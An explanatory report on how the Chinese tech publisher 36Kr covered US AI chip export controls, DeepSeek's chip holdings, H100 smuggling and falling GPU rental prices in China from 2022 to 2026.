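# 36Kr's coverage of US chip export controls and China's AI compute shortage, 2022 to 2026

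## 36Kr, the chips and the export rules

36Kr is a Chinese technology and business news company based in Beijing. Liu Chengcheng founded it in December 2010, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2019. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and 36Kr's interviews and market reports are among the most quoted accounts of how Chinese companies have dealt with these restrictions. Foreign readers often read them second-hand and in translation, without the label showing who wrote the piece.

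### The company and its outlets

36Kr publishes news and sells data to investors, but most of its revenue comes from advertising. 36Kr (2026) reported revenue of 227.9 million yuan (about $33 million) for 2025, of which online advertising brought in 179.7 million, or 79%. Subscriptions brought in 15.1 million, all from 125 institutional investors, down from 231 a year earlier. Marketing and other services to companies made up the rest. The company credited "AI and high-tech companies" with the rise in its advertising sales in the second half of the year, so it earns money from the industry it covers. That is normal for a trade publication, and nothing in the accounts ties an advertiser to a story. Still, a flattering account of a firm's chip stockpile deserves more suspicion than a report of idle servers, because no advertiser would want the report of idle servers published.

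36Kr's ownership is less of a concern than it was. Alibaba, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, was an early investor, and its affiliate Ant Group held 15.1% of 36Kr until it sold its stake in March 2022. According to 36Kr's *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report that foreign companies file in the United States, the listed entity is a Cayman Islands holding company. Chinese law restricts foreign investment in this kind of online business, so the holding company owns no shares in Beijing Duoke, the Chinese firm that earned all of the group's revenue in 2024 and 2025. It controls Beijing Duoke through contracts, which, as far as 36Kr knows, no Chinese court has tested. 36Kr also warns investors that the Chinese government has "significant authority" over how the company does business and may influence its operations at any time.

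Licensing rules constrain the journalism more directly. Since 2017, a Chinese website has needed a permit from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to publish news on politics, the economy or foreign affairs. The same regulator investigated one of Nvidia's chips in 2025. As a Beijing publisher, 36Kr has good reason to write more carefully about China's restrictions than about American ones, so if it doesn't report pressure from Chinese officials, that is weak evidence that there was none.

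Two of 36Kr's in-house brands produced much of the reporting that foreigners quote. Waves (暗涌) covers venture capital and interviewed Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, in 2023 and 2024. Intelligent Emergence (智能涌现) covers AI companies. The site also hosts a great deal of outside writing, both columns by contributors and articles reposted with permission from other publications' WeChat accounts. A line at the top or bottom of the Chinese page usually names the original account. 36Kr lists the loss of outside content providers among its business risks, which suggests that it relies heavily on them.

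ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025), a digest of Chinese-language technology news from a Georgetown University project, credits four of its 23 items simply to "36kr". One of the four is a commentator's view of a magazine's list of AI leaders, which a reader could easily mistake for 36Kr's own reporting.

36Kr's work appears in English on two sites, its own English edition and KrASIA. The English edition publishes staff and contributed articles in what reads like lightly edited machine translation. KrASIA, a separate site, runs 36Kr stories in English alongside pieces from Nikkei Asia. An article there may therefore be 36Kr's reporting or someone else's, and readers can tell which only from the byline. edgar.tools, a service that summarises US company filings, describes the operator of kr-asia.com and the Japanese site 36kr.jp as an associate of 36Kr, which in accounting means a company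 that 36Kr significantly influences but does not control.

### Two errors in the English edition

The phrase "kilocalorie cluster" in 36Kr's English edition is a mistranslation of 千卡集群, which means "thousand-card cluster". Such a cluster links about 1,000 AI chips to work together, usually in 128 servers of eight chips each. 千 means thousand, and engineers use 卡 (card) for a single AI chip on its board. But 卡 is also short for calorie, so 千卡 can also mean kilocalorie.

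That error is easy to spot, but a wrong number that looks ordinary is more dangerous. The English edition gives DeepSeek's 2026 funding round as 500 billion yuan, while other reports give just over 50 billion. The mistake probably comes from the unit 亿, which means a hundred million and has no single-word English equivalent. 500亿 is 50 billion, so a translator who keeps the 500 and writes "billion" makes the sum ten times too large. In dollars, about $7 billion becomes more than $70 billion. Any large sum in the English edition needs checking against the Chinese page, as do chip counts, which Chinese writers usually give in units of 万, or ten thousand.

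### Why the chips come by the thousand

Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training is the step that needs big clusters, as the arithmetic for a model about the size of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 shows. Such a model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and is trained on 2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 8.4 × 10²³ in total. Nvidia's A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. One A100 would need about 213 years to train the model, and a cluster of 1,024 would need about eleven weeks if the work divided perfectly.

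Training a large model also has to be split across chips because one chip doesn't have enough memory. Each parameter typically takes up about 16 bytes during training, including its gradients and optimizer state. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, which would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte A100s before any text was loaded.

When a model is spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange results constantly. They pool their corrections to the model at each training step, and where engineers have split a single layer between chips, those chips also swap partial results many times within the step. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. Nvidia's fast link, NVLink, connects the chips inside a server, and a slower network connects the servers.

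This is why the US government at first targeted link speed as well as computing speed, and why Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links. The table gives peak figures for the server versions. Arithmetic speeds are at 16-bit precision and exclude the "sparsity" shortcut that doubles the number in marketing material.

| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory (size; speed) | Link speed (GB per second) |
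|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 GB; 2.0 TB/s | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 80 GB; 2.0 TB/s | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB; 3.35 TB/s | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB; 3.35 TB/s | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB; 4.0 TB/s | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB; 4.8 TB/s | 900 |

The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but takes 2.25 times as long to exchange data with other chips in the same server. The overall slowdown depends on the job. If these exchanges take up a tenth of a training step on an H100, and nothing else can run during them, the same step takes about 12% longer on an H800. Good engineers can hide part of this small delay by overlapping communication with arithmetic.

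The H20, by contrast, keeps the fast links and has more memory than the H100, but only 15% of its arithmetic speed. That makes it poor for training but decent for inference, because a model must read its parameters from memory again for every token it generates, and memory speed often limits how fast it can do so.

### The rules, 2022 to 2026

Each of Nvidia's China chips falls just below a threshold in the US export rules. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had both a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The A100 scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. The A800 has the same score but links of 400, so it was legal to export to China. In October 2023 Washington dropped the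 link test and added stricter limits for weaker chips, one of which began at a score of 2,400, just above the H20's 2,368.

| Date | Government | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US | A letter to Nvidia requires licences for the A100 and H100 |
| October 2022 | US | General rule with speed and link tests; Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | US | New rule ends A800 and H800 sales; Nvidia designs the H20 |
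| January 2025 | US | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide chip licensing; in May Washington announces that it will not enforce it |
| April 2025 | US | The H20 now needs a licence, and sales stop |
| July 2025 | US | Washington reverses course and promises H20 licences |
| August 2025 | US, China | Nvidia agrees to pay Washington 15% of H20 revenue; Chinese officials investigate the H20 and discourage purchases |
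| September 2025 | China | Pressure widens to another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D |
| December 2025 | US | President Trump allows H200 sales to approved customers for a 25% cut |
| January 2026 | US | H200 applications move from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review |
| January 2026 | China | Customs blocks the H200; two weeks later come conditional approvals for three firms |
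| May 2026 | US | About ten Chinese firms have clearance to buy; licence duty extends to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| August 2026 | US, China | First notable H200 deliveries |
| November 2026 | US | Rule on remote access to chips; House committee releases licence records |

The H20 ban lasted about three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By the time it ended, Beijing had become the obstacle to H20 sales. Chinese trade press items that ETO collected in August 2025 reported that the Cyberspace Administration was looking into alleged backdoors in the H20 for tracking and remote shutdown, which Nvidia denied. They also reported that Tencent said it had enough chips and no plans to buy H20s. Tencent's statement is poor evidence about demand, because a Chinese company had good reason to say that publicly that month, whatever its engineers wanted.

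The same thing happened with the H200 on a larger scale. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* gives the clearest account of the sequence. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered around two million chips by January 2026, when customs stopped the chips at the border. Two weeks later Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" had shipped and called the quantity "trivial", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By late August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, according to the Financial Times.

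The licence records became public on 19 November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the chips requested for China at 3.4 million and the approvals at more than 879,000. Both totals include chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. The approval figure is not a count of chips delivered to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the tables date from 11 May and mark the approved sales "Approved, not shipped".

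Reports differ on each company's US allowance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put it at up to 100,000 chips, as the Financial Times had, while earlier reports gave 75,000. The tables in the records show 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so the lower figure is right for Nvidia unless Washington raised the cap after May. ByteDance and Tencent subsidiaries each had approval for another 75,000 chips from AMD.

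Most of the licensed chips must stay outside the mainland, as James notes, because Beijing wants to protect its own chipmakers. Hong Kong is the favoured site because it meets this requirement, being outside the mainland's customs border, and engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can use the chips over a network. The Next Web treats this as a possible gap in the US rules too. That seems doubtful, since US export law already counts Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there still need an American licence.

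Nvidia has again stopped shipping China its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200 and H20, according to a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in its third quarter, which ended in late October. The 20,000 chips reported in August cannot account for that sum, because each would have had to cost $120,000, several times the usual price of an H200. Either deliveries rose sharply after August or much of the total came from products other than bare H200s.

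Renting chips abroad was the remaining legal route, and Washington narrowed it the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms and that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the rule took effect immediately on 16 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) states more precisely that the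 government filed the rule that day and that it took effect on publication, on 19 November.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million points of total processing performance. An A100 scores 4,992 on this measure and an H100 or H200 about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s or H200s reach the threshold. A cluster of 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese company, would exceed it, but 1,000 A100s would reach less than half of it. Data centres that were already selling that much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

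## 2022 to mid-2024: early buyers and companies without chips

36Kr's own news stories on the A100 ban of 2022 and the A800 and H800 ban of October 2023 don't turn up in web searches in Chinese or English. Its best-known coverage from these years is three interviews. Waves interviewed Liang Wenfeng twice, who had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the first ban, and Intelligent Emergence interviewed Xia Lixue, whose start-up served companies that couldn't find enough chips.

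Companies that missed the A100 had about a year to buy the slowed versions, the A800 and H800. A very large number of these chips went to China, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *DeepSeek* (2025), his testimony to a committee of the US Congress. He had no exact count. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year, but that figure includes products other than AI chips. Former officials told Allen that the US government knew by December 2022 that these sales were undercutting its rule. The government did not stop them until October 2023. Li (2023) reported in TMTPost, a competitor of 36Kr, that Tencent and ByteDance were then still waiting for H800s they had ordered.

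### High-Flyer's 10,000 chips

Liang and two classmates founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models, in 2015. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek. Waves published Liang's first public interview that month, after he had spent more than a decade in business.

*The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili 于丽丽, 2023) reports that High-Flyer had by then built two computing clusters. Firefly I cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 chips. Firefly II followed two years later, in 2021, with about 10,000 A100s. It cost 1 billion yuan, or roughly 100,000 yuan ($15,000) per chip. The Financial Times, which Allen cites, reported more than 10,000 A100s and a cost of more than 1.2 billion yuan for two data centres. The total costs match, though both accounts may well rely on figures from the company.

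Yu also writes that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. This claim made High-Flyer famous in the industry, and Yu credits it to Caijing Eleven, another Chinese business publication.

Yin Qi, chief executive of the AI company Megvii, said in March 2023 that China had only about 40,000 A100s, according to Caixin's *China's AI Charge Part 3* (2023). If so, High-Flyer owned a quarter of them. Five companies with more than 10,000 A100s each would have over 50,000 in total, so the two claims can both be true only if fewer than five companies passed that mark or some did so with other GPUs. Yin's number is one executive's estimate, and neither claim came with a list of owners.

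Yu adds that people in the industry saw 10,000 A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch. That is far too high as a general rule. The Llama 2-sized model that would take about eleven weeks to train on 1,024 A100s would take about eight days on 10,000. The threshold makes more sense for a company trying to match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as Liang planned to. He told Waves that DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4 and study how it worked, and that the experiments and comparisons for this research needed much more compute (chip capacity for training and running models) than copying alone.

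Liang was relaxed about the cost of owning so many chips. He put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware cost per year, or 10 million yuan for Firefly II. That looks low. At half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, it would cover an average of about 230 watts per chip even if none of it went to maintenance. An A100 can draw 250 to 400 watts, depending on the version, before cooling. Either the chips were often idle, the power was very cheap, or Liang was rounding down.

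Liang's view of resale value was better supported. When Waves suggested that GPUs lose 20% of their value a year, he replied that the loss was smaller and called Nvidia's cards "hard currency". A long-term Nvidia partner told Caijing, in reporting translated by Geopolitechs, that the price of an A100 doubled in 2023. Owners benefited from the shortage, at least until GPU rents fell in 2024.

### Did he stockpile against a ban?

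In some retellings, Liang hoards chips because he expects American sanctions. Others don't give that motive but combine separate events. UTS's republished article *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* opens with Liang going into AI research and taking 10,000 Nvidia chips with him. This brief account makes the 2021 chip purchase and the 2023 launch of DeepSeek look like a single decision, and a reader who knows about the ban can easily assume that Liang bought the chips because he expected it.

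Liang gave Waves a different explanation. High-Flyer went from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, and he said the main reason was curiosity about the limits of AI. He said the shock for insiders came in 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals. After OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, it was clear that progress would take a lot of compute. He also said that researchers who have run a small experiment always want to run a larger one. The word "stockpile" came from the interviewer, who was asking about foresight before the ChatGPT boom, and US export rules do not come up in the conversation.

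The dates also support Liang's account, since Firefly II was under construction in 2021 and Washington's letter to Nvidia came in August 2022. A careful buyer could still have bought chips as a precaution, because the United States had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips. But the ban isn't needed to explain the purchase, and the chips went into a working cluster rather than being stockpiled.

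High-Flyer probably bought the chips partly for trading, not only out of curiosity. Liang's claim that a few cards would be enough for purely quantitative investing is hard to believe, because, according to Allen, algorithmic trading firms often run their own data centres and use them to develop strategies with machine learning. Allen also notes that High-Flyer plays down its high-frequency trading, which is politically controversial in China. Liang himself said that some of the research was a search for a way to describe the entire financial market. He was hiring researchers for a new AI lab, so he had good reason to stress curiosity and leave out the trading.

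Allen's think tank report, which accompanies the testimony, quotes Liang on larger experiments and the financial market from "a 2023 interview", then cites "another 2023 interview" for the growth from one card to 1,000. Both passages appear in the Waves conversation, so Allen very likely used two sources for the same 36Kr interview.

### Liang in July 2024

By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek had started a price war. It had released its V2 model in May at 1 yuan per million tokens, which Waves put at about a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices. Liang said DeepSeek's price was slightly above its costs.

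He said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. As translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he added that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. In 36Kr's coverage of the period, this is the most direct statement by a Chinese AI founder that the export rules hurt.

That claim needs some qualification. Fourteen months earlier, Liang had told the same reporter that he was looking for funders and that venture capitalists were wary of a company devoted to research because they eventually want to sell their stakes. So money had been at least a minor problem, even with High-Flyer's funding. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) reported that DeepSeek took more than 30 billion yuan from outside investors in its 2026 funding round, on top of 20 billion from Liang himself. Liang also told Waves in the 2024 interview that any employee with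 an idea could use chips from the training cluster without approval or limit, which doesn't sound like a company short of chips. Perhaps a small staff could share the cluster freely for experiments while DeepSeek still lacked enough chips for the largest training runs, but Liang didn't say this explicitly.

He was also pessimistic about Chinese chips as a replacement. He said Nvidia's lead came from the whole Western technical community, which could see the next generation of technology coming, while Chinese chipmakers had no such community and worked from second-hand information.

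### Four times the compute

Liang also estimated that inefficiency made Chinese companies use four times the compute for the same result. He attributed a twofold gap to model structure and "training dynamics", meaning how well the training process turns computation into a better model, and another twofold gap to data efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of text.

The two factors multiply because, as a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A company with a worse model structure and training process needs twice the computation to get the same quality from the same text. If it also needs twice as much text, it processes twice as many tokens, which doubles the computation again. Training the Llama 2-sized model on 1,024 A100s would then take about 44 weeks instead of eleven, and finishing in the original time would take 4,096 chips.

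Multiplying the two gaps treats them as independent. If a better structure helps a model learn more from each token, the multiplication counts some of the gain twice, and the true figure lies between two and four. Liang qualified his estimates with "might" and "may" and gave no measurements.

The published translations disagree on what Liang was comparing. In ChinaTalk's version, he compares China's best with the best abroad. Cosmia Nebula's translation of Yu's interview has "the best domestic or foreign level", which would mean he was comparing DeepSeek or an ordinary Chinese company with everyone else. ChinaTalk's reading is more natural, because Liang was answering a question about a gap with the foreign state of the art.

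In both versions, Liang was talking about a gap in know-how. That gap would exist even if every Chinese company could buy all the H100s it wanted, so it doesn't measure the damage done by export controls. But it makes a chip shortage worse. A company with a quarter of a rival's chips and a fourfold efficiency gap has a sixteenth of the rival's effective compute. Allen cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gap is about fifteen months of progress, which fits the lag of one or two years that Liang said people usually gave for Chinese AI.

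### How DeepSeek saved memory

V2's low price came partly from a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, a standard model calculates a "key", which determines when the token is relevant, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. Each layer of the model does this in many parallel units called heads. The computer keeps all the earlier keys and values in memory to avoid recalculating them for each new token.

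In a model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, where each key and each value consists of 128 numbers, every token adds 2 × 80 × 64 × 128, or about 1.3 million, numbers to this store. At two bytes each, that is 2.6 megabytes per token, so a text of 32,000 tokens needs 84 gigabytes, more than an A100 can hold even without the model's parameters.

DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values for each token in a layer into one much shorter list of numbers. The computer stores only the short list, and the model uses learned conversions to recover what each head needs. The conversions take some extra arithmetic, but Waves put memory use at 5 to 13% of the standard design's. That percentage applies only to the stored keys and values; the parameters take up as much room as before. In the example, 84 gigabytes would shrink to between 4 and 11, so the same memory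 could serve roughly eight to twenty times as many conversations.

DeepSeek combined this with a "mixture of experts", which also reduces the arithmetic by passing each token through only some parts of the network. Liang said the attention idea came from a young researcher and took a team several months to get working. He described the aim as stronger models from "limited resources". But the memory savings mainly help a company serve users cheaply, and do much less for one that lacks the chips to train its next model.

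### Companies that couldn't find a cluster

Xia Lixue runs Infinigence (Wuwen Xinqiong, 无问芯穹), a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University. Its software lets AI companies run models on chips from Nvidia, AMD and a range of Chinese makers. Intelligent Emergence interviewed him in spring 2024, and Geopolitechs (2024) published a translation that April, titled *Wuwen Xinqiong*.

Like Liang, Xia said that companies building large models had money. They worried about finding enough chips in one place. Cloud companies that would normally rent out computing were developing their own models and had less to spare, so many model companies had to buy machines directly. He thought a model at GPT-4's level or above needed a cluster of at least 10,000 chips, and he said that not all of China's big companies had even one cluster above 5,000. These figures are for single clusters. A company with 20,000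 chips spread over several sites could have plenty of compute and still be unable to train one very large model.

Price was the other obstacle. Xia said that everyone was willing to rent Nvidia's H-series chips, such as the H100 and H800, at 50,000 to 60,000 yuan, but many had to reconsider at 80,000 or 90,000. The translation gives no unit, but the figures make sense as monthly rent for a server with eight chips. At 80,000 yuan a month, one chip costs about 14 yuan, or $1.90, an hour, close to the $2 that Allen uses to estimate the cost of DeepSeek's training. If so, the rent for 10,000 chips rose from about 63 million yuan a month at Xia's lowest price to about 113 million at the highest. Some companies decided that there was no hurry to build a GPT-5 and looked for uses for models at the level of GPT-4 or even GPT-3.5.

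Xia had a commercial interest in describing a shortage, because software that runs models on other chips is more useful when Nvidia's are hard to find. Infinigence had also just announced a plan with Zhipu, one of its shareholders, for a 10,000-chip cluster. Still, outside reporting supports his account. In June, Fortune (2024), relaying a report by The Information, wrote that Chinese companies were rationing their AI services for lack of chips. The video platform Kuaishou had limited the number of people who could test Kling, its video generator. These chips were needed for inference, where Xia had said demand was growing.

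His remark about companies buying their own machines is harder to confirm. The Nvidia partner who spoke to Caijing said the companies buying A100s in bulk in 2023 were mainly large ones such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, with few start-ups among them. Start-ups may have bought smaller lots or other chips. The partner also said some well-known start-ups had asked him for strategic partnerships that involved no payment, so that they could show outsiders they were investing in compute. Start-ups' announcements about their chips in these years may therefore not have involved a purchase.

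### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview said DeepSeek had admitted to having 10,000 A100s. It also cited a guess by Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, which could be H100s, H800s or H20s. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated around 50,000 Hopper chips and warned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s. Both estimates come from the same firm, so they are not independent, and Allen describes the firm's sources as anonymous people in the industry.

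The table covers High-Flyer and DeepSeek together and uses the breakdown that Allen attributes to SemiAnalysis. The last column gives the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed as each group.

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 | 3,200 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | 10,000 |
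| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 | 4,500 |

The 50,000 Hopper chips have about the same arithmetic capacity as 24,500 H100s, nearly eight times that of the 10,000 A100s. That is a big difference, but well short of the "orders of magnitude" in ChinaTalk's introduction. It is also unclear whether all the chips had arrived. TechSpot, summarising the same estimate, described H20s as on order, while Allen counts 30,000 of them as part of the stock. Without those H20s, 20,000 Hopper chips would remain, with more than four-fifths of the arithmetic capacity.

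The cost gives some reason for doubt. SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek's GPU investments exceeded $500 million, and Allen cites its estimate of $1.63 billion for the servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer together. At about $27,000 per chip, that estimate is plausible. But the total is nine times what the Financial Times reported for High-Flyer's first two data centres, and a lot for a fund that ChinaTalk values at $8 billion, especially if the $8 billion is mostly clients' money.

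DeepSeek's own figures reveal little about how many chips it owned. In its paper on V3, the model it released in December 2024, the company reported using 2,788,000 hours of H800 time, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Allen points out that this leaves out the earlier experiments. According to the paper, DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would get through those hours in about eight weeks if they ran day and night. DeepSeek could therefore have reported the same figures whether it owned only those chips or 10,000 more.

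There is good evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s. Allen cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's engineering choices make the most sense on chips with slow links between them, like the H800. A company with only H100s would have had little reason to make those choices. This supports DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3, but DeepSeek didn't need to use every chip it owned for that model.

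Only the H100s raise a legal question, because High-Flyer could have bought all the other chips before the relevant ban. If DeepSeek had H100s, it would have had a strong reason to hide them. Allen mentions, without endorsing them, Chinese media reports that claimed DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, on H100s. He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but his industry sources told him large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. DeepSeek could therefore have obtained 10,000 H100s by then, but the only evidence that it did comes from SemiAnalysis's unnamed sources and those press reports.

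## Late 2024: smuggled chips, falling rents and idle data centres

The US government never allowed Nvidia to sell the H100 to China, yet by October 2024 the country had enough of them for rental prices to fall sharply. Qiu Xiaofen covered the slump for Intelligent Emergence in two articles, one in October on the price of renting Nvidia chips and one in December on computing centres with few customers.

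### Rents fall by half

Qiu reported that the monthly rent for an H100 fell from between 120,000 and 180,000 yuan early in the year to about 75,000 ten months later. Rent for the 4090, a gaming card that can also run AI models, fell from about 13,000 yuan to 7,000 or 8,000.

The October article and its English version, KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, both give these as rents per card. In December, however, Qiu gave 75,000 yuan as the rent for a server with eight cards. Purchase prices show that the December figure is correct. In August 2024 Lianhua, a Chinese food company that had moved into computing, agreed to buy 64 GPU servers at 2.55 million yuan each, according to its stock exchange filing *关于转型算力业务相关进展情况的公告* (2025). The filing doesn't name the chip, but the price is close to the 2.7 million yuan per server that Qiu's December figures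 imply for an H100 cluster. At 75,000 yuan per card, such a server would earn back its price in just over four months, so its owner would have little reason to leave it idle. At 75,000 yuan per server, that would take 34 months, before running costs.

The 4090 figures are implausible for the same reason. The card sold for no more than 19,000 yuan at its peak, so a rent of 13,000 yuan a month would have covered its price in six weeks.

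Qiu's October server price works out to about $1.80 per chip per hour. That matches the international market, where H100 rents had fallen from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 (Cheah, 2024, *Price plummets by 70%*). The Financial Times had found that older chips rented for less in China than in the United States. Four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, according to TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). By late 2024, the ban had not made these chips scarce enough to push rents in China above those elsewhere, at least for customers who needed only a few servers.

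The size of the fall is less certain than the price it reached. Xia Lixue had said that spring that many customers hesitated at 80,000 or 90,000 yuan, which is hard to reconcile with a going rate of 120,000 or more. Perhaps Qiu's early figures were asking prices that few people paid. Age alone doesn't explain the fall. An industry veteran told Qiu it was natural, because rents for a typical chip drop by about 80% over five years. At a steady rate, that would reduce the H100's rent by 47% in its first two years, but the rent fell by about that much in ten months.

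### Where the H100s came from

Qiu wrote that Chinese buyers had hoarded H100s, which entered the country covertly through Hong Kong and Singapore. KrASIA softened this slightly, writing that the chips "made their way into the country", often by those routes. Qiu gave no total and named no traders, because the smuggling was background to an article about prices.

The New York Times had published much stronger evidence in August. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, by Swanson and Fu, drew on company records, visits to businesses in three Chinese cities and more than 85 interviews. One business owner told the reporters about shipping servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, and showed them photos and a message arranging the delivery for $103 million. Procurement documents showed that more than a dozen state-affiliated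 organisations had bought restricted chips. The reporters found no evidence that the chips on sale in the markets had come directly from Nvidia, which said it could not track products after selling them.

The two accounts agree on price as well as on Hong Kong. Per chip, the $103 million deal works out at no more than $51,500, including servers, and Qiu's December cost for a complete H100 cluster at about $48,000. Swanson and Fu note that China doesn't consider these sales illegal, which helps explain why a Beijing publisher could write about them so casually.

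Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal and The Information also found widespread evidence of smuggling in 2024. Nobody knew how large the trade was, but CNAS, an American think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The Chinese business magazine Caijing estimated that China added 700,000 H20s that year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*. Those H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 105,000 H100s. If the median is right and most of the smuggled chips were H100s, the grey market brought in more computing power for training than the legal H20s did.

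### What an idle centre loses

In December Qiu reported that computing centres were renting out only 20 to 30% of their capacity, and some only about 10%. ChinaTalk cites a similar estimate by TMTPost that intelligent computing centres offered 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 and customers used 560 million, or about a third. That is equivalent to roughly 390,000 cards available throughout the half-year, of which 260,000 were idle on average.

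Qiu's example is a thousand-card cluster of H100s, which costs about 350 million yuan to build and 50 million a year to run. If customers rent all 128 servers at 75,000 yuan a month each, the centre takes in 115 million yuan a year. The table shows what happens if customers rent fewer servers at the same rent.

| Rental rate | Income per year (million yuan) | Left after running costs | Time to recover 350 million |
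|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | −27 | Never |
| 60% | 69 | 19 | 18 years |
| 100% | 115 | 65 | 5.4 years |

The centre needs to rent out 43% of its capacity to cover its running costs. At 20%, the owner would lose less money by switching it off, if that saved the whole 50 million.

Qiu's sources were therefore far too optimistic about payback. One said in October that an H100 centre could take more than five years to break even, which is true only if it is fully rented. To break even in seven years, the low end of the December estimate, a centre would need to rent out 87% of its capacity. Perhaps these sources left out running costs, but even then it would need to rent out 43%, still well above what Qiu found. Another expert told Qiu that selling AI services along with the chips could cut the payback time to two years. The centre would then need to earn 225 million yuan a year, almost double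 its rent when full.

Even 5.4 years is too short, because rents were falling. If they kept dropping at the veteran's rate of 80% over five years, a centre that was always full would earn less than its running costs by the fourth year. It would have recovered about 110 million of its 350 million yuan by then.

Unpaid bills were another risk. In June 2024 Lianhua agreed to supply one client with 100 servers for a year for 9 million yuan. The client paid a quarter of that and then missed its payments, so Lianhua sent a termination notice. The contract price works out to 7,500 yuan per server per month, the midpoint of Qiu's October range for the 4090, though the filing doesn't identify these chips either.

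### Why companies built so many

Qiu gave several causes: owners built centres before finding customers, subsidies encouraged construction, companies from unrelated trades joined in, and buyers waited for newer chips.

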